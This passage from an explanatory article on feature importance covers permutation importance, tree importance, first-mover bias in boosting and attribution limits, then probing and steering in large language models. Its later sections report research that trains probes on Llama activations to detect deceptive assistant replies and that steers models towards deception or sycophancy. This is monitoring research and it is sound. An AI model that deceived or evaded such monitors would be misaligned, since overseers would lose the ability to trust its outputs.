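The 2.00 measures how much this formula depends on area, while the 0.02 measures how much information area adds beyond volume. Volume has the same three scores as area. An analyst who removed one feature at a time might conclude that a flat's size hardly affects its rent, although removing both features would raise the error by 3.98.

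Researchers are still developing ways to shuffle features while preserving their correlations. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three methods, including conditional shuffling and a method based on knockoffs, which are artificial stand-ins for the real features. They report that their methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

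### How trees divide credit between correlated features

Correlated features also distort MDI, even though it doesn't require predictions for impossible flats. Scornet analyses a target that equals x₁ + x₂ + αx₃ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are positively correlated and x₃ is independent of both. A split on x₁ also separates high values of x₂ from low ones, so it gets credit for both effects. With a correlation of 0.75 or more, the tree splits on x₃ first only if its coefficient is more than twice as large as those of x₁ and x₂.

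As with interacting features, the total importance of x₁ and x₂ is well defined, but how a tree divides it between them is largely arbitrary. When their correlation is 0.94, one valid tree gives 98% of the total to x₁ and 2% to x₂, and another does the reverse, although both approximate the same function. Here too, Scornet suggests averaging over many shallow trees, hoping they differ enough to balance the scores.

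Boosted trees are harder to balance because each tree depends on the ones before it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that boosting favours whichever correlated feature it happens to use first. They illustrate this with a simplified form of boosting that fits a straight line to one feature at each step. Features A and B each have variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the target is y = A + noise.

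The first step picks A, for which the best coefficient is 1. Boosting applies only a fraction η of the correction, so the remaining error is (1 − η)A + noise. The gain from each feature in the second step is its squared covariance with this error:

gain of A = (1 − η)²

gain of B = ρ²(1 − η)²

The ratio is 1/ρ², or about 1.23 at a correlation of 0.9, so the second step picks A again. B never enters the model, although it would have predicted nearly as well as A.

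This derivation shows less than it seems to, because A already had the same advantage of 1.23 before the first step. It had that advantage because it is the real cause of the target in this example. If boosting started with B and a fraction of 0.1, A's advantage in the second step would grow to 1.29, so going first would hurt B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this simplified boosting alternates between the features when both contribute equally. They attribute the bias in real boosted trees to thresholds, interactions and the random selection of features, which can let an early lead grow over hundreds of trees.

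Their simulations provide better evidence. In one, five features with correlations of 0.9 contributed equally to the target. As a single boosted model grew, one of the five received an increasing share of the importance. Averaging the scores of separately trained models with the same total number of trees kept that share constant.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

The main experiment measured how similar the importance rankings were when the researchers generated new data and trained the models again. They used 50 features in ten correlated groups and repeated the process 50 times. Stability is the average rank correlation between two repetitions, so identical rankings would have a stability of 1. At a correlation of 0.9 within groups, the results were:

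| What the ranking came from | Stability |
|---|---|
| The best of 30 tuned models | 0.958 |
| One very large model with about 15,000 trees | 0.938 |
| The average of 30 models that differed only in their random seeds | about 0.977 |
| The average of a varied selection of models | 0.977 |

These rankings use average absolute SHAP values, so they do not directly show how stable rankings by gain would be. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

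The result for the very large model is weak evidence for first-mover bias, because that model was already the least stable when the features were uncorrelated (0.955, compared with 0.972 for the tuned model) and its predictions were worse. Both single models became less stable as the correlation rose, while the averages did not, which is stronger evidence. But averaging reduces random variation whatever its source, so the cause cannot be identified from the high stability of the averages.

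The differences were much larger on some real datasets. A breast cancer dataset has 30 features, including the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, and 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9. When the researchers changed only the random seeds and kept the data the same, the stability of the single tuned model was 0.376. Averaging over seeds raised it to 0.862, and averaging over the varied selection raised it to 0.925. On the superconductor data, where linear coefficients had alternating signs, stability was 0.840 for the tuned model and 0.964 for the average over the varied selection.

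A stable ranking can still be wrong. In another test, only one of two features affected the target, and their correlation was 0.9. The irrelevant feature got 6.8% of the importance from the single tuned model and 8.9% from the average over varied models. At a correlation of 0.95, its share in that average was 17.3%. Averaging spreads importance across correlated features, even those that don't affect the target. The result also no longer describes the particular model that a bank or hospital uses.

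### Many models with the same accuracy

These retrained models can predict about equally well yet rely on different features. Researchers call the set of models with nearly the best accuracy the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Caraker and colleagues credit Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici with formalising this set in 2019 and showing that a feature's importance can vary widely within it. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting model class reliance, the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type whose loss is close to the best. Reliance again means the effect of shuffling the feature.

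For the 200 flats, the best formula has coefficients of 1 for both area and volume, and area's permutation importance is 2. A formula that uses only one of the two features, with a coefficient of 1.99, has a squared error only 2% higher. Among all linear formulas within about 2% of the best, area's coefficient ranges from 0 to 2 and its permutation importance from 0 to about 8, a range that can't be seen from the best formula's score alone.

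The lower limit of zero means that an accurate model can do without floor area, but size still matters because any such model has to rely on volume instead. If the analyst shuffles area and volume together, keeping each pair of values intact, the importance of the pair ranges only from about 7.4 to 8.5 across the same formulas. Shuffling the pair also keeps the ceiling heights realistic.

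## Why neither method carries over to large language models

The rent formula and the flats tree are easy to explain because five things are true of them:

1. The inputs are a fixed list of named features.
2. Each coefficient or split belongs to one feature.
3. The features' contributions add up, or they interact in ways that someone can list.
4. In a tree, each fall in the training loss comes from a split on one feature.
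5. The resulting list is short enough to read.

Correlated features and interactions already strain some of these premises in ordinary tables. A large language model meets none of them.

### A word has no column and no constant effect

In the table of flats, the first column always holds the floor area. A language model receives a sequence of tokens that can have almost any length, and a position in the sequence has no fixed meaning, so a coefficient for the fourth token would not describe the effect of any particular feature. If every word is one token, the fourth token is "quiet" in "The flat is quiet" and "the" in "The flat at the back is quiet".

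An analyst could instead give each word its own column with the number of times it occurs. This restores a fixed list of named features, but a coefficient is only useful if the word has roughly the same effect everywhere. Suppose a language model rates how favourable a sentence is (the ratings are invented):

| Sentence | Rating |
|---|---|
| The flat is good | 2 |
| The flat is not good | −1 |
| The flat is bad | −2 |
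| The flat is not bad | 1 |

Adding "not" lowers the rating by 3 for the good flat and raises it by 3 for the bad one. The best linear model with columns for "good" and "not" gives "not" a coefficient of exactly zero and explains only a tenth of the variance in the ratings.

Adding a column for the product of the two words' values would fix the model on these four sentences, but a whole language would need too many such columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose weights Meta published in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which form about 8.2 billion pairs. Even including every pair would not be enough. "The flat is not bad, it is good" and "The flat is not good, it is bad" contain the same words the same number of times, so no formula based on word counts can tell them apart.

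Language models handle such cases by recomputing what each token contributes in every new text. Take the word "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank". The model looks up the same list of numbers for "bank" both times. Imagine that the list has only two entries, one for money and one for water:

| Token | Money | Water |
|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| river | 0 | 1 |
| savings | 1 | 0 |

If attention mixes 20% of "bank" with 80% of the word before it, the result after "river" is 0.1 for money and 0.9 for water, and the result after "savings" is the reverse. The model can then predict "water" in the first text and "loan" in the second.

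The 80% looks like a coefficient, but training did not set it. The model calculates it from the two tokens, and it would be different next to another word. Each layer therefore multiplies numbers from one token by numbers that depend on other tokens, which is an interaction, and the next layer does the same with the results. (Real lists have thousands of entries, and none of them carries a label such as "money".)

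### Eight billion parameters

The weights that training does set are far too many to read. Even a toy model has millions. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small network of the same type as a large language model to add three-digit numbers. It has three layers and represents each token by 512 numbers. Attention in each layer uses four square tables of weights, and a further block expands the 512 numbers to 2,048 and shrinks them again:

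4 × 512 × 512 + 2 × 512 × 2,048 = 3,145,728 weights per layer

The three layers together have about 9.4 million. The same count for Llama 3.1 8B, with the dimensions that Meta published, gives:

| Part | Calculation | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Token lookup | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525 |
| Attention in 32 layers | 32 × (2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024) | 1,342 |
| Neurons in 32 layers | 32 × 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 5,637 |
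| Last layer | 4,096 × 128,256 | 525 |

The total is 8.03 billion, and this is one of the smaller language models. Reading one weight per second would take about 250 years.

Even a very long linear model can be explained by its coefficients, because each one can still make sense by itself. But in Llama, only the numbers in the lookup table belong to particular input tokens. The weights inside the 32 layers process every token, whether it is "rent", "not" or a comma, so none of them belongs to a particular word.

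A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Llama has 14,336 neurons in each layer. Grouping the weights by neuron does not reliably match them to single concepts, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The same neuron might be active for prices, French text and closing brackets.

A common explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It gives each concept its own combination of activations instead of its own neuron. Two neurons can hold three concepts like this:

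| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1 | 0 |
| Weather | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer detects a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's numbers and adding the results. For a text about rent, the activations are 1 and 0, and the sums are 1 for rent and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative sums to zero leaves only rent. A text about both rent and weather has activations of 0.5 and 0.87, which give 0.5 for rent, 0.5 for weather and −1 for football, so the layer still detects the right concepts, but more weakly. If all three concepts appear at once, the activations cancel and the information is lost. This works well when the concepts rarely occur together, as is true of most pairs of topics.

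Neuron 1 is −0.5 for both weather and football, so its value alone can't distinguish them. Changing a weight on that neuron affects all three concepts.

### Dividing the loss reduction among the parameters

MDI is possible because a tree grows one split at a time, and each split uses one feature. Language models learn by gradient descent, which changes all the parameters at once. For each parameter, it computes the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new training text.

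A model with three parameters is enough to show the difficulty:

prediction = b × (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)

Suppose both features are 1, the target is 6 and all three parameters start at 1. The prediction is 2 and the squared loss is 16. The slopes are −8 for a₁, −8 for a₂ and −16 for b. If the algorithm subtracts 0.01 times each slope from its parameter, a₁ and a₂ rise to 1.08, b rises to 1.16 and the loss drops to 12.211.

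It is possible to divide this drop among the parameters. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, proposed loss change allocation, which multiplies each parameter's slope by the distance it moved. The slopes change slightly during the step, so the method also computes them at the midpoint and the end, and averages the three values with weights of 1, 4 and 1:

| Parameter | Starting slope × movement | With averaged slopes |
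|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.640 | −0.647 |
| a₂ | −0.640 | −0.647 |
| b | −2.560 | −2.495 |
| Total | −3.840 | −3.789 |

The amounts are in units of loss and their corrected total matches the actual drop, so loss change allocation is the closest counterpart of MDI for a neural network. But about two thirds of the credit here goes to b, which multiplies both features, and the calculation doesn't show how to divide b's share between x₁ and x₂.

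The amounts can also be positive, which means that a parameter moved in a direction that raised the loss. Lan and colleagues tracked several small networks that classify images and found that in an average training step, only 50% to 58% of the parameters that had any effect reduced the loss, and hardly any did so consistently. In one network, the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole of training, while the layers between them lowered it.

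*Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) applies the method to translation models. Using it on a large language model would take a great deal of computation, because Lan and colleagues compute slopes over the entire training set at every step, and language models train on trillions of tokens. The result would be a list of 8 billion amounts, one for each position in a table of weights. Parameters are not concepts, so even a perfect account of which parameters reduced the loss would not explain what the model had learned.

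Kangaslahti and colleagues tried to relate parameters to concepts. Their method, POLCA, divides the change in loss among directions, each of which changes many parameters together. It does this separately for each predicted token, rather than for the average over all the text. They chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at various points in training, then grouped tokens whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction.

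One test on the addition model was whether any group of tokens consisted of digits that require carrying a 1. Such digits made up 51% of the best group when tokens were grouped by ordinary loss, 79% with loss change allocation for single parameters, and 97% with POLCA. These figures describe only each method's best group, and POLCA has more chances of finding a pure group than a single grouping by ordinary loss because it forms new groups for every direction. Still, the gap is large and suggests that combinations of parameters match concepts better than single parameters do.

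Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that a simple grammatical label could describe. But the labels came afterwards, from part-of-speech tagging software and from people who read the examples. They add that a direction may mix several concepts in superposition, that the best choice of directions is an open question, and that the calculations must take less computing power before anyone can use the method on larger models.

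### Removing a part of the model

Researchers perform ablation on the finished model, without using its training history. They switch off a neuron, an attention component or a whole layer, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measure how much the loss rises. This resembles permutation importance, but is applied to a part of the model instead of a feature.

A small rise in loss after removing a component does not prove that the component was unimportant, because other components can compensate. Suppose component A adds 4 to the model's score for the correct next token. Component B comes later, takes A's output as input, and adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 5, which is normally 1. When the researcher removes A, B adds 5. The final score doesn't change, so A appears useless although it normally supplies four fifths of the total.

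Floor area and volume behaved similarly, since dropping either one raised the loss only slightly when the model could use the other. But the analyst had to retrain the model before it could use volume in place of floor area. A neural network can compensate immediately, while processing the same text, because its later layers compute from the outputs of earlier ones.

The choice of replacement also matters. A component may never output zero, so setting its output to zero can give the later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training. This is the same problem as with the flat that has a ceiling of 1.25 m.

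A related effect appeared during training when Lan and colleagues froze the harmful first layer of their image network at its random starting values. The layer could no longer raise the loss, but the network ended up no better because the other layers, especially the neighbouring ones, reduced the loss by less. Although this experiment did not remove anything from a finished model, one part's contribution again depended on the others.

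### The linear last layer

One objection to all this is that a language model does contain a linear model. After the last of its 32 layers, Llama has a list of 4,096 activations. It computes a score for each token in the vocabulary as a weighted sum of these activations, then turns the scores into probabilities. This is logistic regression with 128,256 possible outcomes. For the text "The rent is due on the first of the", the log-odds of "month" against "year" are

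Σ (weight for "month" − weight for "year") × activation

with one term for each of the 4,096 activations. The terms add up exactly, like the €60 for floor area and the €30 for age in the rent example.

The trouble is that the 4,096 inputs have no names, so this layer is not decomposable in Lipton's sense. Mumuni and Mumuni give the pixels of an image as another case of inputs that mean little to people. The activations are worse off than pixels, because even their number and position are arbitrary from a human point of view. Suppose two activations are 3 and 1 and their weights are 2 and −1. The terms are 6 and −1, and the score is 5. Now replace the two activations with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, and adjust the weights to match:

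0.71 × 2.83 + 2.12 × 1.41 = 2 + 3 = 5

A network whose earlier layers produced these new numbers would make exactly the same predictions, but both terms would be positive. The rent formula could also be rewritten using the sum and difference of floor area and age, but people use area and age themselves because those are what they measure and understand. There is no comparable reason to prefer one way of writing the activations, so researchers try to find meaningful directions among them, for instance with probes, which are small models trained to predict a known property from the activations.

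### Scores for the tokens of one prompt

Another objection is that software can score the tokens directly. It can delete a token and record how the output changes. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a token change slightly. Software can also compute SHAP values by treating tokens as features.

Each of these scores is correct for its own sentence, but together they do not give a general account of the model. In the invented ratings above, deleting "not" raises the rating of "The flat is not good" by 3 and lowers that of "The flat is not bad" by 3. A table of explanation methods for language models in *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) classifies every feature-attribution method as local.

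Each score also applies to only one output. The tokens that make "month" more likely as the next word may not be the ones that make "year" more likely. A model that takes a prompt of 100 tokens and generates an answer of 200 makes 200 predictions, and each depends on all the tokens before it. Scoring every earlier token for every prediction gives 39,900 numbers for a single answer.

The output is also partly random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance. To account for this, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace a token with a similar one, collect many answers to both versions of the prompt and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. For example, if two answers to the original prompt have an average similarity of 0.82, and an answer to the original and one to the changed prompt have 0.81, the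 token made little difference. If the second figure were 0.60, the token mattered. In one of their examples, a request for legal advice, the answers were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. This finding is useful to an auditor, but it is only about one prompt.

*Think or Step-by-Step?* (Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami, 2025) averages such scores over many problems to study instructions that people add to a question, such as "Let's think step-by-step". The method removes each word or replaces it with synonyms and related words, and counts how often the model's answer changes. On 20 test prompts with a known key word, such as "Say the word green", it ranked the key word first 90% of the time with GPT-4o mini, compared with 60% for LIME using random deletions.

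With the same model and the same instruction, the most important word depended on the task:

| Problems | Accuracy | Most important word | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT (algebra) | 68% | step-by-step | 28.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92% | step-by-step | 5.8 |
| Big Bench (common sense) | 97% | think | 3.8 |

The differences between the scores partly reflect how hard the problems are. On the algebra problems, the top words from all the tested instructions scored between 26 and 35, including "sure" and "description". When a model is often uncertain, almost any edit changes its answer. The change from "step-by-step" to "think" is better evidence that a word's importance isn't constant, because it doesn't depend on comparing the size of scores between tasks. Gohari Sadr and colleagues acknowledge that they changed one word at a time and so ignored how words work together.

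### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Even for a single input, an attribution may not answer the question that people usually have, which is what would happen if the input were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about methods with two properties:

- Completeness (local accuracy in SHAP's terms): the amounts add up to the prediction minus the average for a reference group.
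- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's amount depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from a reference point to its actual value, averages the slope of the model's output along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance moved.

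The theorem concerns flexible types of model, including neural networks of moderate size. For any behaviour near one input and any number, some model of that type has exactly that behaviour near the input and that number as its attribution. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes its behaviour further away until the average over the reference group produces the chosen number.

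Three models of rent with floor area as their only feature illustrate this. All of them predict €920 for a flat of 65 m²:

| Effect of one more m² near 65 m² | Average prediction | Attribution to floor area |
|---|---|---|
| Adds €12 | €920 | €0 |
| None | €830 | €90 |
| Subtracts €12 | €830 | €90 |

Completeness alone determines these attributions, because the only feature must receive the whole difference. The attribution is zero where the feature has a real effect, and €90 where it has no effect or a negative one.

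In the worst case, using only the attribution to decide whether more floor area raises or lowers the prediction is no more reliable than tossing a coin. The probability of a correct answer when more floor area raises the prediction and the probability of a correct answer when it lowers the prediction add up to at most 1, and a coin toss gives exactly 1.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because a feature's effect is the same at every value. If one more square metre adds €12 near 65 m², it adds €12 everywhere, so the attribution reflects the local effect.

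Attributions that fail in the worst case could still usually be right for real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

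None of these networks was a language model, and the theorem assumes inputs that can change gradually, which tokens can't. Bilodeau and colleagues state, however, that the same proof would work for inputs with more than a few discrete values. The warning therefore seems likely to apply to text, but these experiments didn't measure how badly token scores perform.

They advise defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For example, an auditor can test whether an applicant's name affects a decision by changing the name and seeing whether the decision changes. But a guarantee requires many runs. In their example, an auditor needs roughly 20,000 runs to be over 90% sure of detecting whether a small change to any of ten features noticeably affects the output, even assuming a limit on how sharply the output can change.

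### Loan tables as prompts

The comparison with classical methods is fairest when a language model gets the same table as a tree model. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, using about 396,000 loans from the lender LendingClub. They trained the tree model LightGBM on 80% of the loans, with 21 features such as income, interest rate and the lender's own risk grade. They also gave three language models a list of each test loan's feature names and values, without any example loans, and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay in full.

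LightGBM predicted best. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default, was 0.73. Gemma 2 9B reached 0.67, Llama 3.1 8B 0.65 and Qwen 2.5 7B 0.61.

Because the prompt always has the same 21 named entries, SHAP can treat the language model like any other function of 21 features. The cost is high, at about 440 model runs for each loan, or 110,000 for the 250 loans that the researchers explained with each model. These are the average sizes of some SHAP values:

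| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade (A1 to G5) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade (A to G) | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

All the models relied on similar information, but LightGBM used the sub-grade most, while the language models used the grade. A sub-grade of B3 already implies a grade of B, so a trained model gains little from the grade. The language models largely ignored the length of the loan, which LightGBM had learned to use from the training data.

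A higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM and lowered it in all three language models. AlMarri and colleagues treat this as a sign that the language models depart from classical logic and may be less reliable. It is at least as plausible that LightGBM's result is the odd one. Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so most people would expect the language models' direction. LightGBM also uses the sub-grade, which is closely related to the rate, and strongly related features can get opposite signs when a model uses both.

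The researchers also asked each language model whether a feature makes repayment more or less likely. The answers often, but not always, matched the SHAP values. Gemma's answer was that a high debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but its SHAP values for high ratios were positive.

This experiment works because the prompt supplies a fixed list of named features, which ordinary text lacks. The SHAP values describe how the models respond to these loans in this format, not how they would handle a letter from the applicant or even the same facts in a paragraph.

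Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested whether language models could explain other models' predictions, rather than explaining the language models themselves. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features. They took the correct ranking of features from coefficient times feature value for the logistic regression and from SHAP values for XGBoost.

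When the prompt included the correct ranking, GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash copied it almost perfectly, with one wrong feature name in 3,000 outputs. In another test, the prompt contained only the loan's features, its outcome and the predicted probability, and the language models had to name the four most important features. Random choice would get 4 out of 24, or 17%, right on average:

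| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Without worked examples, several results are below chance. For the logistic regression, the reference ranking may partly explain this. Unless the features were centred first, multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value compares a borrower with zero rather than with the average borrower, so a feature with large values can rank high for everyone. Two worked examples helped more with the logistic regression than with XGBoost, probably because the regression applies the same coefficients to every loan.

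Many different formulas give the same probability for one borrower but rank the features differently, and the prompt with no examples doesn't contain the information needed to tell which formula the bank used. Newer language models may guess better, but they would still lack that information. Geng and colleagues conclude that banks should calculate the attributions with established methods and use language models only to put them into words.

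## Linear models fitted to a language model's activations

An analyst can again use a linear model's coefficients if the inputs are a language model's activations instead of its words. Llama 3.1 8B computes 4,096 activations for every token in every layer, so the activations of one layer form a table with one row per token and 4,096 columns. The analyst can use this table to train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts a named property, such as whether a statement is true, from activations that still have no names.

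### How to train a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect deception in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Label some texts. They took 306 true facts and wrote two conversations for each, both ending in the fact without its last five words. The conversations differed only in an opening instruction, which described the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other.
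2. Collect the activations. They ran the language model on each conversation and kept the activations for the tokens of the fact. Had they included the instruction, the probe could simply have detected the word "deceptive". They used layer 12 of 32, the earliest layer that separated the two groups best in a comparison on the training texts.
3. Fit a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which predicts the label from the standardised activations. The score of a conversation is the average over its tokens.
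4. Test the probe on facts that it has not seen, and then on other kinds of deception.

The last step is essential because there were only about 490 training conversations for 4,096 activations. With so many more activations than conversations, a linear model can separate almost any two groups of conversations, even randomly labelled ones. Palikhe and colleagues describe a related worry that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reflecting what the language model has learned. One control is to assign an arbitrary label to each word and check how well the same kind of probe learns these labels.

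On unseen facts, the deception probe had a ROC-AUC of 1.000, so it ranked every deceptive conversation above every honest one. On two datasets with other kinds of deception, its ROC-AUC was 0.722. In the smaller dataset, the honest and deceptive conversations contained identical answers. As in the training texts, only the situation described at the start made an answer deceptive. Four of the five probes that Bajwa and Poesio tried scored above 0.95 on this dataset. In the larger dataset, the answers differed, and the best probe reached only 0.706. Earlier researchers reached 0.964 on the larger dataset with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the size of the language model may also matter.

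### One direction instead of 4,096 coefficients

A single coefficient of this probe means very little because the activation it multiplies is not a named feature and many activations are correlated. Without a regularization penalty, the training data would not even determine the coefficients uniquely.

The coefficients are more meaningful together than individually. If there are only two activations, we can draw them as a point on a sheet of paper and their coefficients as an arrow. The probe's score depends on how far the point lies in the direction of the arrow. Replacing the activations with their sum and difference, as in the earlier example, changes both coefficients but not the score, because it redraws the axes without moving the point relative to the arrow. The same is true in 4,096 dimensions. A claim about the direction, for example that moving along it makes the model treat a statement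 as true, therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary axes used for the activations.

The direction still has to be estimated, and the estimate is no more stable than other coefficients of correlated features. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) points out that it can change with the penalty's strength and the random seed, especially when there are few examples.

A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. For example, one could have estimated BMI from the inputs of Chen and colleagues' mortality model, even though the model didn't use BMI. Similarly, a language model may compute something that reveals whether a statement is true but never use it to choose its next word.

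### Suppressors among the activations

Suppose the first of two activations is the sum of a statement's truth (1 or −1) and its formality (2 or −2), and the second is the formality alone. These are the same numbers as in the four-row table of a signal and a disturbance, so the best weights are again 1 and −1, and the second activation is a suppressor.

An alternative to logistic regression is the difference of class means, which is the average of the activations over the true statements minus their average over the false ones. The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0), which correctly points along the first activation only. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that this difference is proportional to the forward pattern of the best linear classifier if the activations vary in the same way within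 both classes.

They also use a formula that moves gradually from one direction to the other:

direction = (S + λI)⁻¹d

Here d is the difference of the class means, S is the table of covariances within the classes, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The number λ works as the penalty does in ridge regression: the larger it is, the less the covariances count. For the two activations this gives the following directions, scaled so that the first number is 1:

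| λ | Direction | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (1, −1) | 1.00 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 0.875 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.75 |

The difference of means is the worse detector because its score also depends on formality. For instance, a formal false statement scores higher than an informal true one.

The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, depends on the data. In the example it is 0.71. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, so the choice of direction hardly mattered. For honesty it was 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model, whose honest and dishonest texts overlapped more.

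The choice also matters when deleting information from a model. If the analyst removes the probe's direction from the four rows, both activations become the average of the original two. They then average 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, so a new probe could still detect some of the difference. If the analyst instead removes the direction between the class means, only the formality remains. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) proves that, in general, removing the forward pattern eliminates all the linearly readable information, while removing the probe's direction disables only that probe.

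### Changing the activations

Researchers use steering to test whether a model uses a direction. They add the direction to the activations while the model processes a text and observe whether the output changes.

In the example, a formal false statement has the activations (1, 2). Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), gives (3, 2), the activations of a formal true statement. Adding (1, −1), which lies along the probe's direction, gives (2, 1). The probe then classifies the statement as true, but this addition also halves the statement's formality and produces activations that no statement in the table has. If a later layer uses only the first activation, its input changes half as much as with the difference of means, but if it subtracts the second activation from the first, as the probe does, both additions change the result equally. So the probe's accuracy doesn't determine which direction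 is better for steering.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that the difference-of-means direction affected LLaMA-2-13B's answers much more than the logistic regression direction. They derived both directions from statements about cities, added each one to the model's activations while it read false statements about Spanish vocabulary, and asked the model whether the statements were true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepted the false statements as confidently as true ones. The difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although both classified the statements about as accurately. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

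However, their comparison put logistic regression at a disadvantage. They made each push just long enough for that direction's own probe to score the average false statement the same as the average true one. For the two activations, the push has length 1.41 along logistic regression's direction and length 2 along the difference of means. The push along logistic regression's direction is always shorter unless the two directions coincide.

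Sadeghi and Becker removed this disadvantage by scaling every push to have the same average effect on the model's predictions for neutral Wikipedia sentences. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The best probes had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But steering the models towards true answers along the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means.

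For positive and negative sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two had a 27% to 56% stronger effect. Most of that advantage disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched. In 59 of 60 cases across ten layers, three models and both properties, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe.

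Logistic regression usually detects better and the difference of means usually steers better. Bajwa and Poesio confirmed this for deception and high-stakes conversations, but found the reverse for sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user's false claim. In their sycophancy texts, the two replies differed mainly in the last word. Their steering used a difference of means averaged over all the words, which diluted this contrast, while the best direction came from a probe that learned which words to emphasise. The exception may therefore come from how they combined the words.

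The result also depends on which output researchers measure. When Bajwa and Poesio steered a model towards deception, its answers about whether an assistant in a transcript was deceptive changed, but its own replies hardly became more deceptive. On the two datasets with new kinds of deception, the ratings of its replies moved by at most 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A language model gave these ratings, and nobody checked them against human judgement.

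Some probes fail this test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model carries an error forward through its written reasoning, but steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), by contrast, steering along a learned direction for correct answers shifted the results by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest negative and strongest positive push, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. The comparison with random directions matters because any strong enough push will disrupt a model.

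Broken text can also raise the success score for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers a model between conflicting instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain text. One setting had a success score of 0.276 although 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. After excluding such text, the direction that best separated the activations scored only 0.156. The average of four logistic regression directions, one for each conflict, scored 0.530. Averaging probably cancels what is specific to one conflict, so logistic regression can produce a useful steering direction if it learns from varied enough data.

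### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder tries to discover the missing named inputs by itself. It is a small network with two parts:

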